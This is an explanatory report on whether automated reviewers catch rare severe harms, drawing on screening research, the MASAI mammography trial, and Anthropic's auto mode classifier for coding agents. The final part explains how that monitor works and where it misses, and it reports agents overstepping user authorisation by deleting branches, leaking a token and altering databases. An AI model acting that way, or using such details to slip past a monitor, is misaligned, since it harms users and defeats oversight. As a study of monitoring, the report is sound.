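# Does automated review catch the rare, severe harms that human reviewers would find?

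## What is automated review, and why do rare, severe harms test it differently?

Automated review is the use of software to decide whether to allow something, such as keeping a post up, running a command or shipping a new product feature. An automated reviewer takes in an item and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person. Some automated reviewers are classifiers, models trained to sort items into categories. Others are large language models that read written rules along with the item. When a language model grades or flags another system's output, researchers call it an LLM judge.

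Many classifiers produce only a score, and something else turns the score into an action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this setup at Facebook and Instagram. One model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team.

### Three arrangements of machines and people

In the simplest arrangement the automated reviewer works alone and its verdict takes effect at once.

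In another, it decides most items itself and passes the rest to a person. The self-driving company Nuro built a small version of this for its coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small model checked each action before an agent took it, approved about 90% as routine, and sent anything sensitive to a human on Slack.

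People can also make the decisions with a machine's help, for instance by having it sort the queue. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated this for Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. In their simulation, software ranked the tweets and human moderators worked down from the top until their hours ran out.

Passing cases to a person helps with false alarms, since the person can overrule a bad flag, but it does much less for misses. A dangerous command that Nuro's small model took for routine would never have reached Slack, and moderators run out of time before they reach a hateful tweet with a low score. A flag doesn't guarantee that the harm stops, either. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation's mental health'* includes TikTok's account of a self-harm livestream that its AI flagged within minutes. The stream still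 stayed up for around 15 minutes, and the moderator who received it got an error message when trying to take it down.

Companies are now replacing human reviewers in several settings. On social media, Meta handed roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and plans to pass 90% for some types of content, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. For product launches, software would handle up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments, according to internal documents cited in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In programming, Anthropic has made a classifier the default approver of its coding agent's actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). AI developers also use language models to probe and grade other AI models. In education, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs,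 Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges that check what MagicSchool's AI products tell teachers and pupils.

### The measures, in one worked example

Suppose an automated reviewer handles 1,000,000 items. Of these, 100 are severe, meaning each would do great damage if it got through, and the rest are harmless. The reviewer flags 90 of the 100 severe items. It also wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 4,000.

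| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 4,090 | about 995,910 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios between numbers in this table:

- *Recall* is the share of truly harmful items that the reviewer flags, here 90%.
- The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 10%.
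- The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags, here 0.4%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 90 out of 4,090, or about 2%.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 0.01%.

This reviewer has high recall and a tiny false-alarm rate, yet a person working through its flags would open about 44 harmless items for every severe one, because harmless items outnumber severe ones by 10,000 to 1. On a test set of 10,000 items in which 1,000 are severe, the same reviewer would flag 900 severe items and 36 harmless ones, a precision of 96%. A precision figure therefore means very little without the prevalence of severe items in the data used to measure it.

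When MagicSchool's team checked 4,002 flags from its LLM judges, 24 pointed to a real failure, a precision of 0.6%. The team also had a second LLM judge re-examine 140,000 reported failures from six months of evaluations, and it could not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that once real failures become rare, a false-alarm rate as low as 1% is enough to hide them among the false alarms.

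Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. The reviewer in the example is 99.6% accurate, but one that let every item through would be 99.99% accurate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check AI agents handling customers' transactions, cites earlier work on the same problem, which is that accuracy looks better than it should when one class of item vastly outnumbers the other.

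The 10 severe items that the system missed are in the unflagged pool, at a density of about one in 100,000. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged items would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. False alarms are easier to count than misses because only flagged items are sent to a person.

The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on the *threshold*, the score above which the reviewer flags an item. Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall in the example from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 2%. The reviewer then finds five more severe items but also produces about 16,000 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

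Real data can be harder to classify than invented data. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled from all public posts on Twitter on one day in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall. The ranking was respectable, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. But flagging everything in that top 3.2% would still miss the other half, and only roughly one in twenty flagged tweets would be hateful.

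All of this assumes that somebody knows which items are harmful. Testers score a reviewer against verdicts they treat as correct, called the *ground truth*. These verdicts usually come from people's labels, or sometimes from what happened later. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two authors labelled every post in a test set from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. The procedure was careful, but the labels still reflect three people's reading of a policy.

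The measured prevalence of a harm depends on who labels the samples and how they are trained. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how its staff labelled the samples. A harm can therefore appear to grow by about half even when what people post hasn't changed.

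### How an average hides the worst cases

*Severity* is how much damage an item does if it gets through review. A classifier's score normally estimates how likely the item is to be harmful at all, so a clear but trivial violation can score higher than an ambiguous item that could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose there are 10,000 violations, of which 10 are severe and 9,990 are minor. A company's old reviewer caught 80% of the minor violations and nine of the severe ones. The new reviewer that replaces it catches 88% of the minor violations and five of the severe ones.

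| | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violations caught | 7,992 | 8,791 |
| Severe violations caught | 9 | 5 |
| All violations caught | 8,001 | 8,796 |
| Severe violations missed | 1 | 5 |

Total catches rise by about 10% and overall recall goes from 80% to 88%, but severe misses go from one to five. That increase can't be inferred from the overall figures, because ten items among 10,000 are too few to noticeably change the average. If the new reviewer had missed all ten severe violations, total catches would still have risen by 9.9%.

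The company may still have been right to switch. The new reviewer stops 799 more minor violations and lets through four more severe ones, so the switch is a net loss only if a severe violation does more than about 200 times the damage of a minor one. That seems easily true when comparing a credible threat of murder with a rude comment, but it may not be true of other pairs. The company can't make this comparison from the overall figure alone.

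Published figures often give only overall results. Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these numbers come from internal tests, with no independent check and no description of the method or of what counted as an error. The figures also aren't broken down by severity, so the AI systems could be missing fewer severe violations than human reviewers, more, or the same number.

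One remedy is to test the severe cases separately. MagicSchool's team did this when it made its LLM judges less likely to flag. It wrote 570 synthetic test cases, each an unmistakable failure that a particular judge should catch, and all 21 judges still caught all of theirs. Rohlfs and colleagues present the result as a check on coverage of severe cases, not as an estimate of recall on real traffic. The smallest set for any judge had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is statistically compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%.

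### Four questions that comparisons run together

When a company says that its automated reviewer "beats" people, it may mean that the reviewer catches more overall, that it catches what a person would have caught, or that it catches the most severe cases. The claim's meaning also depends on whether the person in the comparison was a careful expert or a tired one.

Even the question about overall performance can have two answers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared language models that can process images and video with professional reviewers in brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded human recall on drugs, alcohol and tobacco and on children's content. On death, injury and military conflict, one of them reached a recall of 0.95, against 0.96 for the humans. But the humans had the better F1 score, which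 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, in every category. The models found about as much unsuitable content as the humans but raised more false alarms, so the two are close to tied if only misses matter, and the humans are better if the cost of following up false alarms matters too.

Two recall figures can't show whether the machine catches what a person would have caught, because they don't measure how far the two sets of catches overlap. In the example of the million items, suppose that a human reviewer would have caught 60 of the 100 severe ones. The machine, which catches 90, is plainly better, but its 10 misses might all be among the person's 60, or none of them might be. If they all are, keeping both reviewers would catch everything, and dismissing the person would let 10 severe items through. If none are, the person adds nothing. Finding out requires giving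 both reviewers the same items and comparing the results case by case, as Anthropic did for its coding agent. Studies of whether LLM judges agree with people don't usually do this. *Catching One in Five* points out that the main line of such research measures whether a judge ranks answers as a human would, which doesn't show what the judge misses.

Severe cases need to be counted separately because enforcement may not depend on severity. Tonneau and colleagues sampled one day of tweets and found that about 20% of the hateful ones were gone from Twitter five months later. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to be gone than the rest, but the researchers caution that, because violent tweets are so rare, their test could have detected only a large difference. The same limit applies to almost any attempt to measure performance on the worst cases.

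Companies can be vague about which human reviewers they compare their systems with. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares its AI systems with its "most experienced reviewers", but deploys them once they do consistently better than its "current methods", which could be a much lower standard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says more directly that its classifier is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who read every command carefully.

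A human baseline can also be weak because of the task rather than the person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested LLM judges on AI-written clinical notes with facts deliberately left out. The best set-ups found between 24.6% and 36.9% of the omissions. The paper included no human test, but in an earlier study, physicians working without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. That is similar to the judges' rate, but a doctor with the source and enough time might do far better, and nobody measured that here. A hospital deciding whether to replace its present checks would want to know how its own doctors do on an ordinary day. To learn how many dangerous omissions both the doctors and the LLM judges miss, it would need a careful expert to review the same notes.

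## What has screening in medicine and airport security shown about people and machines?

Radiologists and airport screeners were searching long runs of harmless images for a few dangerous ones well before anyone automated content moderation. Psychologists have measured how often people miss the target in this kind of search. In a large randomised trial of breast screening, software took over part of the work and researchers then counted the missed cases.

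### People miss more when there is less to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Two years later the same group used realistic X-ray images of luggage, and searchers missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

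*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained observers also miss rare targets. The most informative test took place in a working hospital. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal screening queue under fictitious names. They spread the scans over nine months, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study.

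The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The study couldn't avoid this, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer, and nobody could ask them to read thousands of normal scans in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should, if anything, try harder with real patients. The team chose cancers of varying difficulty, including some that an earlier reader had missed, so the 30% isn't an estimate of radiologists' everyday miss rate.

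People seem more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that turned up in fewer than 0.15%. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so low expectations may not be the only reason they missed them. Either way, a reviewer who does well on common violations could still be poor at catching rare kinds.

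### A higher bar and a shorter search

Part of the explanation is sensible reasoning from base rates. Suppose a smudge is ten times as common on scans with cancer as on scans without. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the smudge has a 91% chance of showing cancer. If 0.3% do, the chance is about 3%. Someone who has learned that cancers are rare will therefore want more evidence before reporting one.

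The criterion is psychologists' term for how much evidence a person demands, and it corresponds to an automated reviewer's threshold. Evans and colleagues point out that raising it for rare things works well in most of life. But it works badly when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates a person's criterion from their ability to tell targets and non-targets apart. If *H* is the share of targets the person finds and *F* is their false-alarm rate, then

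*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A high *d′* means good discrimination, and a high *c* means reluctance to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved *c* towards caution by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on *d′*. Whether the searchers were professionals or novices made no significant difference.

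The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, which often means that weaker results went unpublished. Most of the experiments also put a target in 2–5% of images, and few tested rates below 1%, which are typical of cancer screening and baggage checks.

The hospital experiment only partly fits this account. The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference small enough to be chance. If they could discriminate equally well in both places and were just more reluctant to flag cases in the clinic, their miss rate there would have been about 17% by the formulas above, well below the 30% that Evans and colleagues observed. With only 50 cancers, chance could explain some of the gap, but there may also have been another cause.

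One possible reason for these misses is that people stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In the 2005 experiment, searchers correctly answered that there was no tool much faster when tools were rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Searchers will miss a weapon they never look at, whatever their criterion for reporting one. Some misses may also come from pressing the wrong button. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, searchers who keep answering "no" can develop a habit of pressing that button too quickly.

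### Which remedies work, and why airports plant false weapons

Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet. Filming people improved detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

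One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there, and people often picked the real one. But this method produces a suspect in every image, including the great majority that contain no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking people to decide whether their suspect was a real target, the effect came back. People could often pick out the right item but still went wrong when deciding whether it was a target.

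Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right was associated with a larger drop in their willingness to report a target. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an improvement from misleading feedback, but a hospital probably couldn't use that for long.

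Making targets less rare has worked best. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven manipulations, and the only one that raised detection was a burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback. It also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered individual planted targets through the task and got a similar benefit without a measurable rise in false alarms. In their eye-tracking experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to about 76%.

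Airports already use software, called threat image projection, that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the software immediately displays a message that it was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives several reasons for using it: the planted images make threats appear more often, provide feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and make it possible to measure each screener's performance. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require it, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

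A screener's misses normally go unnoticed among the unflagged items, but planted weapons are recorded in advance, so the system can calculate recall on them exactly. That score will overstate recall on real weapons if they look different from the planted ones, or if screeners learn to spot something artificial about the inserted pictures.

Planted targets also improve detection only of things that resemble them. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, and in one version planted only one of the two. The students got better at detecting the planted letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes similar to the letter planted most often, while inspecting about as many items as before. An airport that plants only guns may therefore get screeners who are better at finding guns but no better at finding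 anything else. The match needn't be exact, though, since Wolfe's group saw a benefit when the planted guns and knives were different examples from the real ones.

Inserting test cases isn't always better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this didn't raise detection above what two readers achieve.

### A randomised trial of AI-supported mammography

Many breast screening programmes require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently, even though the great majority show no cancer and radiologists are in short supply (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over some of this reading without causing more cancers to be missed.

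Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

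The first results, which concerned safety, covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was reassuring that detection hadn't dropped. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 in the full trial, with 44% less reading work in the AI-supported group.

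Those figures count only the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if there is no next round.

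| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (called "sensitivity" in medicine) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are useful because finding them doesn't depend on the screening reviewers. If the software and the radiologists all overlook a tumour, comparing their verdicts won't reveal it. But when the tumour grows and a doctor eventually diagnoses it, researchers can count it against the screening method that missed it.

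The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of reader error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and found nothing in the rest, even in hindsight, perhaps because the tumour was hidden or hadn't formed yet. This is less of a problem for MASAI because randomisation should have made undetectable cancers about equally common in both groups.

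### How much the interval-cancer result proves

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse than standard reading, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. The result rules out a large increase in missed cancers but doesn't establish a decrease.

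Recall, here meaning the share of all known cancers that were found at screening, rose significantly with AI support, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and little of it from fewer cancers surfacing afterwards. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening with AI support and about 265 without, a difference of 75. They imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and about 93 without, a difference of 11.

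Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. But by the end of the follow-up, doctors had found about 420 in the group screened with AI support and about 360 in the standard group. Chance may explain some of the gap. If it doesn't, the standard group had dozens of tumours that hadn't yet come to light. Some would surface later, which would mean AI support found such tumours early, and others might never cause trouble. The European position paper favours early detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Even this unusually good method of counting misses therefore includes only those that come to light during the follow-up.

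Gommers and colleagues also broke the interval cancers down by type, a kind of severity count that Meta's published averages lack. The AI-supported group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to have the best prognosis (43 against 59). All three differences favour the AI-supported group, but the comparisons are descriptive and the numbers are small.

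Radiologists read every scan in both groups, so if the software gave a low score to a scan with an obvious tumour, one radiologist still had a chance to catch it. MASAI therefore tested removing the second reader from most scans and giving the remaining radiologists software to help. It can't show what would have happened if women with low scores had been sent home without a radiologist reading their scans.

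The low-prevalence effect is a reason for caution here. The software puts most of the cancers in the group of mammograms that two people read, which makes cancer even rarer in the other group. Radiologists might be less alert when reading that second group, particularly if they know that the score is low. MASAI measured only the combined effect of making cancer more common in one group and rarer in the other. That effect was good, but it might not be with different software or a different cut-off.

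### When nobody reads the scan

*Performance across different versions* tested software by itself, comparing two releases of an AI model on old mammograms. The older release, numbered 1.7 like the one in MASAI, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The upgrade therefore made the software better at spotting cancers that screening already found, but not those it missed.

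Suppose a programme has 100 cancers, of which radiologists find 75 at screening and 25 surface later. Going by these percentages, the newer version would give a score of 10 to about 70 of the 75 and 11 of the 25, for a total of 81, which is more than the radiologists found. But if the programme discarded every scan below 10 unread, it would lose about five cancers that its radiologists now catch, or about ten with the older version. The extra 11 might not be caught either, because a radiologist would still have to act on the score, and in most of the Swiss interval cancers there was nothing for a person to see.

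The comparison is slightly unfair to the software, because "found at screening" means found by the existing process, so the software can at best match that process on those cases. Results also depend on the type of test. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, in the series *ESR Essentials*, summarise a review in which AI working alone clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, where people read a set of scans for research. AI performed only about as well as radiologists when it was compared with their original verdicts on consecutive screening patients.

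*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates how many cancers would be missed with no human reader. In its model, screening by AI alone missed 85 cancers, against 144 with conventional double reading, and produced 4,097 false positives. These figures are projections from assumed accuracy rates, so they can't reveal a kind of cancer that the software overlooks.

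Hospitals can also add software without removing any human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In the trial, this worked better than conventional double reading. The software can flag cases the radiologists missed but can't dismiss cases they flagged, which is safer when its blind spots are unknown. However, this approach saves no reading time, and organisations usually want the software to save time.

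### From scans to posts and commands

The effect of rarity on people probably extends beyond X-rays. Researchers have found it with letters, luggage, skin lesions and road hazards. A moderator who sees one credible threat among thousands of posts is in a similar position, as is a developer who approves one harmless command after another. But the direct evidence is about searching images, and reading text could be different.

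If the effect does carry over, tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items overstate how well human reviewers perform. People who miss 12% of the harmful items in such a test might miss 30% at work, where harm is rare. Rarity doesn't change how software scores each item if it scores them separately against a fixed threshold, so its miss rate on a given kind of item should stay the same. A company that used a balanced test could therefore conclude that its people were as good as its software, even though they would miss more at work.

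MASAI also gives an idea of how large a proper comparison needs to be. The trial included more than 100,000 women and recorded about 175 interval cancers, but the result was still too imprecise to show whether misses had gone down. The reviewer in the earlier worked example misses 10 severe items per million. At that rate, collecting 175 misses would take about 17 million items, which a large platform has, and some way of learning about every miss.

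Most other reviewers find it harder than medical screeners do to learn what they missed. An aggressive tumour missed at screening is usually diagnosed later, and doctors can trace the diagnosis back to a particular woman's scan. If a moderator lets a threat through and violence follows, nobody may connect the two. If a coding agent leaks a password, the owner may never find out. Delayed outcomes can reveal misses in some other fields, but only where somebody records the outcome and can trace it to the original decision.

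Breast cancer is also a fairly stable target. Next year's tumours will look much like this year's, so results on old scans help predict results on new ones. Content rules change, and so do the people who apply them. Meta's retraining of its reviewers, for example, raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram. Coding agents gain new tools, which give them new ways to do damage. A set of planted cases built from last year's incidents may therefore miss new kinds of harm, just as an airport's library of gun images may miss new kinds of weapon.

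Baggage screening is a closer comparison than radiology, because smugglers try to avoid detection, as do people who reword a banned post until it stays up. Relying on one automated reviewer makes this worse. A wording that gets past it once will probably get past it everywhere, and running the same classifier again on the same post won't catch what it missed. Human readers differ from one another, and the same reader can judge differently on another day. In the hospital experiment, every cancer that one radiologist missed in the clinic could be found by another reader, or by the same one on a different day.

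The MASAI trial took years to produce an answer, even though the disease changes little over time, nobody was trying to evade detection, and outcomes could be measured reliably. The last women joined in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. By then, researchers were already testing a newer version of the software.

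## What happens when a classifier replaces the person approving a coding agent's actions?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally paused before each file edit or command so the developer could approve or refuse it. The pauses exist because an agent can do damage while trying to help, and Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and an agent tried to alter a live database.

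In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to read the plans but click through the commands. Anthropic says that after enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue.

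Many developers had stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A classifier that takes over approvals may therefore replace a careful reviewer, someone who clicks "approve" without looking, or no reviewer at all.

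### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode, its classifier-based approval system, in March 2026. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to turning the checks off.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, user-written rules that forbid an action or require a prompt for it apply before the classifier runs. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review, as do actions covered by narrow permissions the user granted earlier, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends blanket permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

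Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect these edits afterwards and undo them with version control, software that records changes to a codebase. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as file contents and web pages, because these might contain text written to manipulate an AI system. However, the classifier then lacks information it needs to judge some actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier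 never receives the list, so it can't check whose job it is.

Anthropic varied how much information the classifier received. The classifier did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions when it was also given the agent's explanations and results. When it was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked some that users had clearly requested.

Anthropic's instructions to the classifier contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review or interfere with other people's work. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and the instructions are strict about this. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

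The decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step before it gives a final verdict. The second stage can therefore approve harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch dangerous ones that the first stage passed.

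When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually needs only one retry and doesn't interrupt the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the developer how to proceed, or shuts down if it is running unattended. If the classifier misses a dangerous action, the action runs, and there is no similar safeguard.

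Anthropic has kept changing the system. The classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. It now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page. The results below come from several versions between March and October 2026.

### The first published error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results on three sets of actions. The first, used to measure false alarms, contained 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to do what the user wanted but went beyond what the user had allowed. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the organisation.

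| | False-alarm rate, real actions | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure here because it comes from dangerous actions that agents really attempted. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

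The choice of the 52 cases could also bias the result. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are subtler, the classifier probably misses more of them. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 cases, so that stage's 6.6% may be better than it would be on new cases.

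In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent might overwrite the branch's history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

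### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The March results included no human reviewers. For a direct comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

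The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers had approved and allowed six they had refused. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
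| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 137 of the 143 commands that the testers caught, or 96%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier, since they refused 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

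The remaining 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both, and Anthropic can count them only because they were planted cases.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and the low-prevalence effect could both explain the drop, but the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

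### How far the experiment generalises

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large for chance to explain, so any doubts have to be about the design.

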